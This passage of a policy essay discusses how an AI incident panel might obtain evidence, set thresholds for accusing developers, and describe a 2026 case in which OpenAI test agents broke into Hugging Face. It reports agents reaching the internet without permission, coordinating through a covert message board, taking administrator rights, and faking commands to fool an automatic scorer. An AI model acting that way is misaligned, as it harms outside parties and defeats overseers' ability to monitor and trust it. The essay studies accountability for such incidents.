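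Critics replied that OpenAI had got the good publicity of an independent investigation while keeping control of it. When Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, SE Gyges (2026) made a broader case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to turn down the audit.

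The critics are right that OpenAI had the power, but the public would have known much less without its invitation. The critics' point is decisive for an accusing panel, because OpenAI would probably have given its visitors fewer than six days, or none, if it had known they might publicly accuse it.

### Better terms at Anthropic

Anthropic has since offered a METR team much more access, similar to an employee's, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The Ukrainian journalist Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, details of model design and confidential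 exchanges with lawyers. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

A company's formal rights to redact are a poor guide to how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own risk report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers how far they depended on the redacted evidence.

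Some of this is unavoidable, since an investigator who sees more secrets will have more to leave out. But readers then have to trust the investigator's judgment. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity a month after the OpenAI investigation, objected to relying on opaque judgment in this way in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards on that basis. A panel could reduce the problem by giving the adjudicator the full evidence and the public a redacted version. The accused company should not decide what the adjudicator sees.

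### Subpoenas, licences and contracts

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a federal body that could investigate without being invited. Their model is the NTSB, which can issue subpoenas, talk to employees and hire outside experts. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. According to Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena would let the new body open an investigation only after a clear trigger, confine the investigation to that incident, protect certain confidential information by law, and have one agency take the lead so that a company did not face several investigations at once.

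With a subpoena, investigators could have asked about May, or about OpenAI's safeguards, without OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI would have had to take any objection to a judge. But investigators would still have needed to know what to ask for. OpenAI's first search produced less than a quarter of the transcripts that the researchers eventually reviewed, and they recognised the gap partly because OpenAI staff explained how the company had chosen the data. Employees who testify under a subpoena, after a briefing from the company's lawyers, may volunteer less, so a panel with legal powers should still ask for voluntary cooperation first.

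Regulators can sometimes compel disclosure without a subpoena. In Europe, the AI Office can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for ignoring a formal request for information, or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A licence to train or sell frontier models could require developers to cooperate with the panel. A regulator could then suspend the licence of a developer that refused, though that threat may be too severe to be believable over a few missing documents. This approach would also need a new law, because no US statute yet requires frontier developers to hold a licence.

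Developers could promise by contract to open their records after an incident, which would require no new law. Large customers, such as government departments, could refuse to buy from a developer that had not made this promise. Developers could also make it to one another. Anthropic mentions that companies signing the White House accord in September pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, so a more specific promise would have some precedent. The best time to sign is before an incident, when no company knows whether it will be the victim or the accused. But a developer could break the contract and pay damages, or decline to renew it, and a contract would not bind developers who never signed.

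Subpoena power held by a public body is the best of these options for a panel that intends to make accusations. If Congress does not grant this power, the panel should insist on contracts that let it choose the dates and questions and announce any refusal to cooperate.

### What an oath can and cannot do

A witness who knowingly lies under oath in an official US proceeding can go to prison for up to five years. Lying to federal investigators is usually a crime even without an oath, so a government panel would gain only a limited benefit from requiring one. A private panel could ask witnesses to take an oath, but it could not make lying a crime on its own authority.

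An oath also helps to hold witnesses to their account. If a witness changes their story at trial, the other side can read out the earlier testimony. In federal courts, jurors may treat an earlier inconsistent statement as evidence of what happened if it was made under oath at a proceeding. If the statement was unsworn, they can normally use it only to judge whether the witness is reliable.

Sworn testimony would be most useful for understanding people's decisions. The panel would want to know what OpenAI's on-call staff had seen when they let the test continue on 27 June, whom they told, and whether anyone had discouraged them from interrupting tests. Logs might show only part of this.

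A sworn answer can be true and still mislead. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked the film producer Samuel Bronston under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because he had not said anything false, and held that the lawyer should have pressed him. A panel that questions AI engineers needs someone who knows the technology well enough to notice when an answer is about a different system than the one asked about.

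Agents cannot usefully take an oath, since they do not face prison, and their transcripts are not wholly reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had appeared to run one command while running another. These cases were small, obvious tests of the technique, and the agents apparently wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. An engineer can swear to having copied a log faithfully on a certain date, and to how they chose what to copy, but not that the log accurately records what the agent did.

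### Saving the evidence in time

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day it discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that held the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much but could not rule it out. Most of the transcripts also had small gaps, partly because the agents' working environments had reset and wiped recent activity.

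What happened to the main model shows that safety and preservation can conflict. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had broken into another company, but this prevented outsiders from testing whether it would do the same again. Keeping an encrypted copy was much better than deleting it, because OpenAI could later let investigators run the model in a secure setting.

The panel should be able to order a developer to preserve its records on the day an incident becomes known. The order should cover the model, the agents' transcripts, the test settings, and staff messages about any alerts. Someone should keep a copy where no agent can alter it.

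For several days in July, nobody would have known which developer to send such an order to, because Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. All frontier developers would therefore need to keep basic records of what their agents do, whether or not anyone suspects an incident. Anthropic took about four months to notice the first of its model's visa applications, so a developer that deleted its logs after three months could have lost the evidence. Six months seems a sensible minimum, although storage would be expensive. The area of OpenAI's system that the agents used as a message board contained about 20 million files and directories, of which only 1.2 million carried the agents' messages.

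### Employees who want to talk

An employee can tell the panel which records exist and where to look. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing some employees for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The protection covers reports that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

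This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not cover reports to a private panel. An engineer who saw agents reach the internet in May might also have struggled to describe it as a danger on the scale of fifty deaths. A better law would protect any employee or contractor who honestly reported a suspected incident to the panel, and would override confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports.

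Even a good law against retaliation mostly helps after the company has retaliated, and the teams involved are often so small that colleagues could guess who had talked. The panel could protect its sources by using their information to find documents and basing the accusation on those. The company could then examine and dispute the evidence without learning who had pointed to it. A subpoena can also help, because an employee who is willing to testify can truthfully tell their manager that they had no choice.

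### When honesty helps the other side in court

A developer that answers the panel candidly may provide evidence for a lawsuit against itself. In its lawsuit, California already cites what it describes as admissions by OpenAI officials about losing control of agents.

After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, a law firm working for the bank brought in the security company Mandiant to investigate. Customers suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. A developer that expects to have to hand over its own incident reports may tell its engineers to explain incidents by phone and write down as little as possible.

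The mildest remedy is to keep the inquiry secret while it lasts, as grand juries do. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes how a small organisation can do this, using six levels of confidentiality and codenames for the most sensitive projects. But a victim like Hugging Face needs to know at once which passwords the agents stole and how they got in. The panel should tell the victim whatever it needs to protect itself, and keep the rest private until the panel decides whether to accuse. The victim's time limit for suing could also expire during a long inquiry, so the law should pause it until the inquiry ends.

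A safe harbour, which GovAI wants to try, would promise lighter treatment to companies that reported early and fully. If it only reduces fines, the public bears the cost, which seems reasonable in return for an early warning. But if it also blocks lawsuits, victims have to cover their own losses, as Hugging Face would have had to after an attack it had done nothing to cause.

Congress chose something in between for transport accidents. Litigants may not use the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they may use its investigators' factual reports. An AI panel could similarly keep its accusation and the company's explanations out of civil trials while leaving the logs available. The victim would still have to make sense of the logs. The investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and few small companies could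 afford to repeat it. The panel should therefore give the victim its factual timeline as well as the raw data.

Limited immunity is for individuals, since a company in the United States cannot withhold its records on the ground that they incriminate it. An employee, however, can refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them. Prosecutors can overcome the refusal by promising not to use the testimony, or any leads from it, against the employee in a criminal case, though the victim can still sue.

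This kind of immunity can ruin a later prosecution. In 1987 Congress used it to question Oliver North, a White House aide, about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury convicted North of three crimes in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside, partly because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. The panel should consult prosecutors before requesting immunity for anyone, and should prefer to request it for junior staff who can explain what their superiors knew.

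A company or witness that lies to the panel should lose all of these protections. The protections also should not cover records that existed before the inquiry. Otherwise, a developer could keep an embarrassing log from the victim by handing it to the panel.

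## How strong a suspicion should be before the panel accuses

Even with full access to a developer's records, the panel would seldom be certain that the company had failed. Waiting for certainty would leave many real failures unreported, while accusing on a hunch would harm companies that had done nothing wrong. The panel therefore needs a threshold of suspicion, the probability of a real failure at which it should accuse.

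### Weighing the two mistakes

Let F be the cost of an unfounded accusation, M the cost of missing a real failure, and p the probability that the failure was real. An accusation turns out to be unfounded with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of staying silent is p × M. Accusing is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

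p > F / (F + M)

If an unfounded accusation is as bad as a missed failure, the threshold is 50 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if an unfounded accusation is nine times as bad as a missed failure, and falls to 20 per cent if a missed failure is four times as bad as an unfounded accusation.

Some legal scholars explain standards of proof in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives possible thresholds of just over 50 per cent for ordinary civil cases, 75 to 80 per cent for "clear and convincing evidence" and 95 per cent for criminal convictions. The approach has critics, but Günther (2026) argues in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that judges should minimise expected loss.

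*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) compares choosing a threshold to a doctor's decision to treat a patient who may be ill. The doctor should consider how much the treatment would help a sick patient and how much it would harm a healthy one. The panel can allow for this by measuring M as how much worse it is to miss a failure than to correctly accuse the company. If the company has already fixed the fault, told its victims and published what happened, an accusation may achieve nothing. M is then close to zero, and the panel should not accuse the company even if it is sure of the facts.

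F depends on what happens after the accusation. If an adjudicator hears the case within weeks, an innocent company pays some legal bills and has a difficult month. If nobody ever hears it, the company can lose customers for years because of the suspicion. Suppose M is 4. With a prompt hearing, F might be 1, so the threshold is 20 per cent. Without a hearing, F might be 12, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent. This is roughly why New Jersey's court required stronger proof for a grand jury to criticise an official than the probable cause needed for an indictment.

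M rises with the severity of the hazard. If F stays at 4 and M rises from 4 to 36, the threshold falls from 50 to 10 per cent. But a more severe hazard usually makes the accusation more damaging too. A developer would much rather be suspected of filing unwanted visa applications than of nearly shutting down a hospital. If F and M both increase tenfold, the threshold stays the same. The panel can limit F by keeping the accusation narrow, for example by accusing a company of ignoring an alert on a certain date rather than of endangering the public.

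Nobody can measure F and M precisely, and panel members would disagree about them. They could still agree in advance on roughly how much worse one mistake is than the other, and publish the answer. They would find it harder to be fair once they knew which company was involved.

### What happens to 200 invented reports

As a made-up example, suppose the panel receives 200 reports in a year and 20 of them describe real failures. Staff screen the reports and pass 80 per cent of those 20, but they also wrongly pass 15 per cent of the other 180.

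The screening passes 16 real failures and 27 unfounded reports. If the panel made an accusation in all 43 cases, only 37 per cent of its accusations would be sound. The share is this low, even with a fairly good check, because unfounded reports outnumbered real failures nine to one at the start. By the formula, accusing at 37 per cent makes sense only if a missed failure does at least 1.7 times as much harm as an unfounded accusation.

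Now suppose a second team checks the 43 cases again, with the same error rates but with errors independent of the first team's. On average, 12.8 real failures and about 4 unfounded reports remain, so 76 per cent of the accusations are sound. The panel could then reasonably accuse even if an unfounded accusation were three times as harmful as a missed failure.

The second check removes about 23 unfounded accusations but also loses 3.2 sound ones, so the panel misses 7.2 real failures instead of 4. The check is worth having unless a missed failure does more than about seven times as much harm as an unfounded accusation. For a hazard that serious, the panel should act on the first check alone.

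The result also depends on who sends in reports. If another 200 unfounded reports arrived, the first check would pass 30 of them, and the share of sound cases would fall from 37 to 22 per cent even though staff were working just as carefully. A panel that publishes its error rates should therefore also publish how many reports it received.

For the same reason, a threshold does not determine the ratio between the two kinds of mistake. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and many people take this to mean that jurors should be 91 per cent sure before convicting. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that this threshold will not reliably produce ten mistaken acquittals for each mistaken conviction, because the ratio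 depends partly on how well jurors can tell the innocent from the guilty.

### When a second report adds something

The second check helped so much because its mistakes were independent of the first check's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which this condition fails. Two security cameras point at the same spot. If the first records someone who only looks like the defendant, the second probably records the same person, so it adds almost no evidence.

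A second competitor's support adds little to a report if both competitors have the same reason to embarrass the company. Suppose the first competitor's report has passed the first check and has a 37 per cent chance of being sound. The second competitor would also gain from an accusation, and would back the report 90 per cent of the time if the failure was real and 80 per cent of the time if it was not. Of the 16 real failures and 27 unfounded reports that pass the first check, it would back 14.4 and 21.6 on average. Its backing therefore raises the chance that the report is sound only to 40 per cent, whereas the independent check raised it to 76.

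The stolen credentials in the July 2026 break-in were much better corroboration. OpenAI and Hugging Face found the same ones in different computer systems before either knew it was investigating the other's incident. A panel should give far more weight to a match like that than to a dozen companies saying they share a concern.

Some evidence can meet the threshold without showing anything about what the particular company did. In a well-known puzzle, a bus runs over a colour-blind woman in a town where the Blue Bus company owns 80 per cent of the buses. It is 80 per cent likely that a Blue Bus hit her, yet most people think she should not win a lawsuit on that figure alone. Hugging Face was in a similar position in mid-July, when it did not know whose agents had attacked it. If one developer had been running 80 per cent of the world's capable agents, the panel could have put the probability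 that this developer was responsible at 80 per cent.

The panel should not accuse a company on that basis, because the largest developer would then have to answer for every untraceable incident, and being careful would do little to protect it. The panel should require evidence that connects the incident to the company, such as a credential, an account or a log entry.

The panel should also ask whether any evidence is missing. The legal scholar Dale Nance argues that a court should have all the evidence that a conscientious investigation would normally produce. If the panel's staff never asked for the relevant logs, the panel should wait until they have. But if the developer refused to provide them, their absence should not count in its favour, or developers could avoid accusation by refusing.

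### Holding a report until another matches it

A witness may keep quiet for fear of being the only one to speak. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way around this, mainly for sexual harassment at universities. A victim deposits an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret until someone else names the same person, then forwards both allegations. Depositors do not know whether anyone has filed before them, so they cannot copy an earlier complaint unless they are colluding.

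Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who each harass between one and four students. They assumed that without an escrow, 10 per cent of victims would complain openly, and 20 per cent of the rest would join in once a complaint was public. They also assumed that 5 per cent of the open complainants and 15 per cent of the silent victims would use an escrow instead if one existed. In the simulation, the escrow raised a harasser's average chance of being investigated from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent.

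This is a modest gain, and nearly three quarters of the deposited allegations never found a match. When the escrow required three allegations instead of two, 97.1 per cent went unmatched. Professors who had harassed only one student became slightly safer, because a few victims who would have complained openly instead deposited a complaint that nobody saw. In a version where 70 per cent of victims would have complained openly without the escrow, it reduced investigations a little.

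The simulation's assumptions came from informally asking professors and students, and it included no false claims. Ayres and Unkovic concluded that escrows are most likely to help when much wrongdoing goes unreported, many wrongdoers reoffend, few claims are false, and people who might be accused can also deposit their own accounts.

Reports from one AI company about another do not fit these conditions well. There are few developers, an incident may have only one victim, and competitors have reasons to make false or exaggerated claims. A competitor could also deposit a weak allegation just to find out whether anyone else had filed one. Hugging Face could not have used an escrow that matched reports by the name of the accused, because it had no name to give. And if agents are still attacking somebody, the panel cannot hold the report in escrow until a second victim appears.

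Employees of a single developer are better candidates. An OpenAI engineer who saw agents reach the internet in May might have deposited a report that the panel would open only if a colleague filed one too. The match would protect both of them, though it might only confirm a single event they had both seen. The panel should open any report of a continuing danger, even without a match, and tell depositors this beforehand. Ayres and Unkovic would also let depositors turn their allegation into an open complaint at any time.

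### Protecting a lone informant

Sometimes only one person knows about a failure, so no second report will come. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this case with an authority, one person who may be misbehaving and one potential informant. The suspect can credibly threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes.

If the authority intervenes whenever the informant speaks and never otherwise, an intervention proves that the informant has talked, so the threat against the informant keeps them silent. The authority learns more if it sometimes intervenes without a report and sometimes does nothing after receiving one, because its response then reveals less about whether the informant talked.

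The panel could protect informants by making private inquiries. It might examine every frontier developer's records twice a year, choosing some topics at random, and use these visits to look into what informants had told it. A manager who was asked about monitoring alerts could not then conclude that an engineer had complained.

The panel could not do the same with public accusations, because accusing an innocent company to protect a source would be outrageous. It also could not ignore a credible report of a severe hazard just to keep a manager unsure whether anyone had talked. With only a handful of developers, an unusual question could still reveal the source, especially if only three people had worked on the system concerned. The model also depends on the authority sticking to its policy, which would be difficult if the panel had to explain publicly why it had not acted on a warning that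 turned out to be right.

### Who speaks first

*Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) examines how much to believe accusations that have no hard evidence behind them. In its model, a guilty person may harm somebody in each of two periods, while an innocent person may meet people who hold a grudge. True victims and false accusers both want an arrest and face the same drawbacks to accusing, so the authorities cannot tell them apart by their incentives. In the paper's main case, an arrest takes two reports.

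The model separates true from false accusers using the assumption that offenders tend to repeat their crimes. A true victim therefore has more reason to expect another victim. Speaking first encourages that person to come forward, so a true victim gains more from it than a false accuser does. In one numerical example, true victims put the chance of another victim at 30 per cent, and false accusers put the chance of another false accuser at 10 per cent. About 22 per cent of the true victims report at once, compared with 8 per cent of the false accusers.

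Lee and Suen conclude that a late report deserves less belief than a prompt one, because true and false accusers are equally willing to join in once somebody else has spoken. They also criticise escrows, which keep reports sealed, because a report nobody can see cannot encourage others to come forward. One of the escrows they criticise is Callisto, a reporting system for sexual misconduct that eight American universities had adopted by 2017. Two reports from an escrow are therefore less credible than two open ones, though an escrow stops people from waiting for somebody else to go first.

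The assumption about repeat offending seems reasonable for AI developers, since one weak safeguard can cause many failures, but the assumption about false accusers is much weaker. A company that invents a complaint against the market leader can expect several other competitors to welcome it, while a company that has suffered a real but unusual accident may doubt that anyone else has had one. If false accusers expect more support than true ones, the model's result reverses, and false accusers are more likely to speak first.

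A delay in reporting is also a poor guide, because an outside victim could take months to notice an incident, just as Anthropic took months to notice its model's visa applications. The panel should ask both when the incident happened and when the reporter discovered it.

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) reaches a gloomier conclusion by assuming that the offender plans ahead. An offender who fears a heavy punishment avoids harming several people, so a true victim has less reason to expect that there are others. Potential accusers still want to act together, and their reports can become almost uninformative. One proposed remedy is milder punishment. The model fits AI incidents less well, because OpenAI did not choose to attack Hugging Face the way an abuser chooses a victim.

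These models also assume that nobody can check what an accuser says, but AI agents usually leave logs, even if incomplete. The panel should treat a second report mainly as a reason to ask for the logs, and base any accusation on what they show.

### Private inquiry before public accusation

If the panel can only accuse or stay silent, it must take large risks in doubtful cases. A private inquiry gives it a third option. Suppose an unfounded accusation and a missed failure each carry a loss of 100, and an inquiry carries a loss of 25, counting staff time, delay and the mistakes it might still make. If p is the probability that a failure occurred, doing nothing has an expected loss of 100 × p, so an inquiry is better once p exceeds 25 per cent. Accusing at once has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), so it is better than an inquiry only when p exceeds 75 per cent.

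Instead of a single threshold of 50 per cent, the panel would now have a lower one for opening a private inquiry and a higher one for accusing publicly. Of the 200 invented reports, the 43 that passed the first check each had a 37 per cent chance of being sound, enough for a private inquiry. If the second check served as that inquiry, the reports that passed it would have a 76 per cent chance of being sound, just enough for a public accusation. The panel would close those that failed, which would have only a 12 per cent chance of being sound.

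The harm from a private inquiry exceeds 25 if the inquiry leaks, which is a real danger in a close-knit industry. It also exceeds 25 if the hazard is continuing, because each week of delay could add to the harm. The panel would then have to accuse at a lower probability or warn potential victims while it investigated.

### How many votes an accusation should need

A panel of five could require anything from one vote to all five before it accuses a developer. The table applies four possible rules to the same 200 reports. It assumes that members judge each report separately and, as before, that each votes to accuse in 80 per cent of the real failures and 15 per cent of the unfounded reports.

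| Votes needed, out of five | Real failures passed, out of 20 | Real failures missed | Unfounded reports passed, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 19.9 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Three | 18.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Four | 14.7 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Five | 6.6 | 13.4 | 0.01 |

Requiring a unanimous vote almost eliminates unfounded accusations, but it misses two thirds of the real failures. It would also let one member with ties to the accused company block the case. Requiring four votes works better than requiring three, unless a missed failure is clearly worse than an unfounded accusation.

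The table is too optimistic because real members' mistakes would not be independent. They would read the same file, and if a staff summary left out something important, they would probably all miss it. If the five always voted alike, every rule in the table would pass 16 real failures and 27 unfounded reports, the same as one person deciding alone. Members should therefore write down their own estimates of the probability before discussing a case, and at least two should work from the original records instead of the summary.

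The number of votes required should depend on what the panel is deciding. Two votes seem enough to open a private inquiry, which does limited harm if the suspicion is wrong. A public accusation should need three votes if an adjudicator will hear the case promptly, and four if the company may never get a hearing.

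## Describing an incident between two companies without dividing the blame

After the panel votes to accuse a company, someone has to describe the incident, and even accurate wording can shift the blame. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 through flaws in Hugging Face's software. Someone who read only about the flaws might conclude that Hugging Face had been careless.

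Air accident investigators face this problem whenever an airline and a manufacturer both contributed to a crash. They explain accidents without accusing anyone, so a panel that makes accusations could borrow some of their methods but not all of them.

### How investigators separate cause from fault

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the rules for air accident investigations in Annex 13 to its founding treaty. An investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". Annex 13 defines causes as the actions, omissions, events and conditions that led to an accident, and adds that identifying a cause does not imply fault. The final report gives the facts, analysis, conclusions and recommendations, in that order. Other countries involved, such as the one where the aircraft was built, have sixty days to comment on a draft.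 The investigators must amend the report in response or, if the commenting country prefers, attach its comments.

People still fight over causes under these rules. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board, after a faulty sensor triggered software that pushed the nose down. Ethiopia's investigators traced the sensor fault to an electrical problem that probably dated from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. It also complained that the Ethiopians had not properly attached its comments to their report, and published the comments itself. Neither side needed to mention fault, because a manufacturing defect would clearly point to Boeing, unlike a bird strike.

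The NTSB ends its investigations by stating a "probable cause", which is its best explanation of why an accident happened and may be ice or a cracked bolt. Grand jurors also look for probable cause, but the term means something different in their work.

The law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in damages suits, so an airline has less to fear from answering investigators candidly. The investigators may still testify about the facts they found, but must not give opinions.

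Airlines and manufacturers help the NTSB gather those facts because they know the aircraft best. They may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and the NTSB's own staff write the analysis. Even so, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield, Stanley and colleagues, 1999), a study by the RAND research institute, warned that companies likely to face lawsuits have a conflict of interest when they help to investigate. An AI panel would also need OpenAI's engineers to explain OpenAI's logs, but the engineers should have no part in deciding what the logs prove.

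### One crash, an investigator and a grand jury

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road at night. In November 2019 the NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed as contributing factors that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to stop them from becoming complacent. It also listed the victim's crossing away from a crosswalk and insufficient oversight of such tests by Arizona's transport department.

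Prosecutors had already decided they had no basis for charging Uber. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The NTSB explained the crash much better than the indictment did, but its findings did not force Uber or Arizona to answer to anyone. The grand jury indicted one person and left out what her employer had done to make the crash more likely. An AI panel could make the same mistake by accusing an engineer who dismissed an alert, but it would largely avoid this if it accused only companies.

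The NTSB's findings also come close to assigning fault. They use words such as "failure", "inadequate" and "insufficient", which imply that people did less than they should have, and readers can infer who was at fault.

### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

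In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread safety warnings. It asked the space agency NASA to run the system because pilots did not want to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, then publish many of the reports in a database.

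A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not apply if the violation was deliberate or criminal, led to an accident, or showed that the pilot was unfit to fly. It also does not apply if the FAA had found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record if it learns of it from another source. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names left in.

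The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It now receives roughly 100,000 a year and has collected more than two million, whereas the United States has about 1,200 civil aviation accidents a year. Health care and heavy industry also collect near-miss reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that analysts can use such data to review single cases and to look for patterns across many.

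### Do these systems prevent accidents?

Flying has become far safer since the 1970s. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. But airlines also got more reliable engines, better flight simulators and instruments that warn of high ground and other aircraft, so the trend doesn't show how much investigators or confidential reports contributed. NASA's reports don't resolve this either, because they are voluntary, so more reports may not mean more mistakes.

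There is better evidence that protecting people makes them report more. In 2001 Denmark promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment to aviation staff who reported incidents. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, wrote that Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 per year. Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time, so the increase cannot be attributed to the protection alone. The figures do not show whether controllers made fewer mistakes afterwards.

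*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) looked for an effect on safety itself by comparing US airlines' accident records over time, from 1990 to 2007, while allowing for lasting differences between airlines. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses that were obviously dangerous, but not after near misses that had seemed harmless. This is a correlation and does not isolate the effect of the NTSB or NASA, but it suggests that collecting reports is not enough if nobody recognises the danger in them.

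Something similar happened at OpenAI. One team had seen agents using their message board in May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

Each system also has a drawback. Confidential reporting brings out mistakes that nobody else noticed, but because the names are removed, the public cannot tell whether one airline keeps making the same mistake. The NTSB can name a company and describe its weaknesses but cannot hold it accountable for them. A grand jury can indict a named person, but people who fear being charged tell it as little as they can.

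If an AI panel promised companies the kind of protection NASA offers and then used their reports to accuse them, they would soon stop reporting. A separate body should collect confidential reports, and the panel should have to find its evidence elsewhere.

### Three ways to describe the Hugging Face break-in

Investigators usually keep facts apart from analysis, which suggests writing three documents about an incident like this one: a record of events, a statement of causes and an accusation. Here is how each might begin and where it would start to imply fault.

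| Document | Example | Where it begins to imply fault |
|---|---|---|
| Record of events | On 26 May an agent on OpenAI's systems reached the internet without permission. On 8 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. On 11 July agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. | When the writer chooses loaded words or leaves out one company's part |
| Statement of causes | The server that supplied software to the agents could pass their requests to the internet. The agents kept working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Flaws in Hugging Face's software exposed its credentials. | When it ranks the causes or includes something a company did not do |
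| Accusation | OpenAI should explain to the adjudicator why it resumed the tests on 8 July although one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet in May. | At once, because it states a suspicion. It becomes a verdict if it adds that OpenAI was careless |

Even a record of events needs careful wording. OpenAI wrote that it "did not enable the same level of safeguards" in its tests as in its public products. ElcomSoft, which makes forensic software, wrote that OpenAI had "deliberately switched off" the model's refusals. Both descriptions are fair, but "deliberately" makes an ordinary feature of such tests sound reckless. A neutral record would state which safeguards were off, who decided this and why.

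Blameless language can mislead too. OpenAI wrote that the wider implications of the message board "were not yet understood" in early July. Readers can't tell from this who knew about the board and whom they told, which is the most important question. OpenAI also mentioned "publicly exposed" Hugging Face credentials without explaining who had exposed them. If Hugging Face's users had posted their own credentials online, the phrase would be unfair to Hugging Face. Both companies should therefore check the record before the panel publishes it, and the panel should put any remaining disagreement in an appendix, as under Annex 13.

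A statement of causes is harder to keep neutral. A condition usually counts as a cause if the incident would not have happened without it, and too many conditions meet that test. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts them into three kinds: features of the AI system, features of its surroundings, and errors in how the agent understood its task. The break-in had all three. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during training. The agents could reach the internet through the software server. They also thought that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. It did not, so much of the attack could not have improved their scores.

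Some causes trace back to people outside both companies. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A list of causes that began with impossible tasks would make the test's creators look responsible, although they had no control over how OpenAI ran the test.

Omissions are the hardest part of an incident to describe without assigning blame. If a plant dies because nobody watered it, people say the gardener's neglect killed it, not the postman's, because watering it was the gardener's job. Calling an omission a cause usually assumes that somebody had a duty to act. So "OpenAI did not tell its security leaders about the May events" is close to an accusation, even though it sounds like a fact about causes.

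An investigator can accept this because the purpose is to recommend repairs, and nobody has to defend themselves against the findings. The panel, however, accuses a company. It should publish the record and the accusation, state how the incident is linked to that company, and leave all other causes to a no-blame investigation. In July, the link was that the agents had run on OpenAI's computers.

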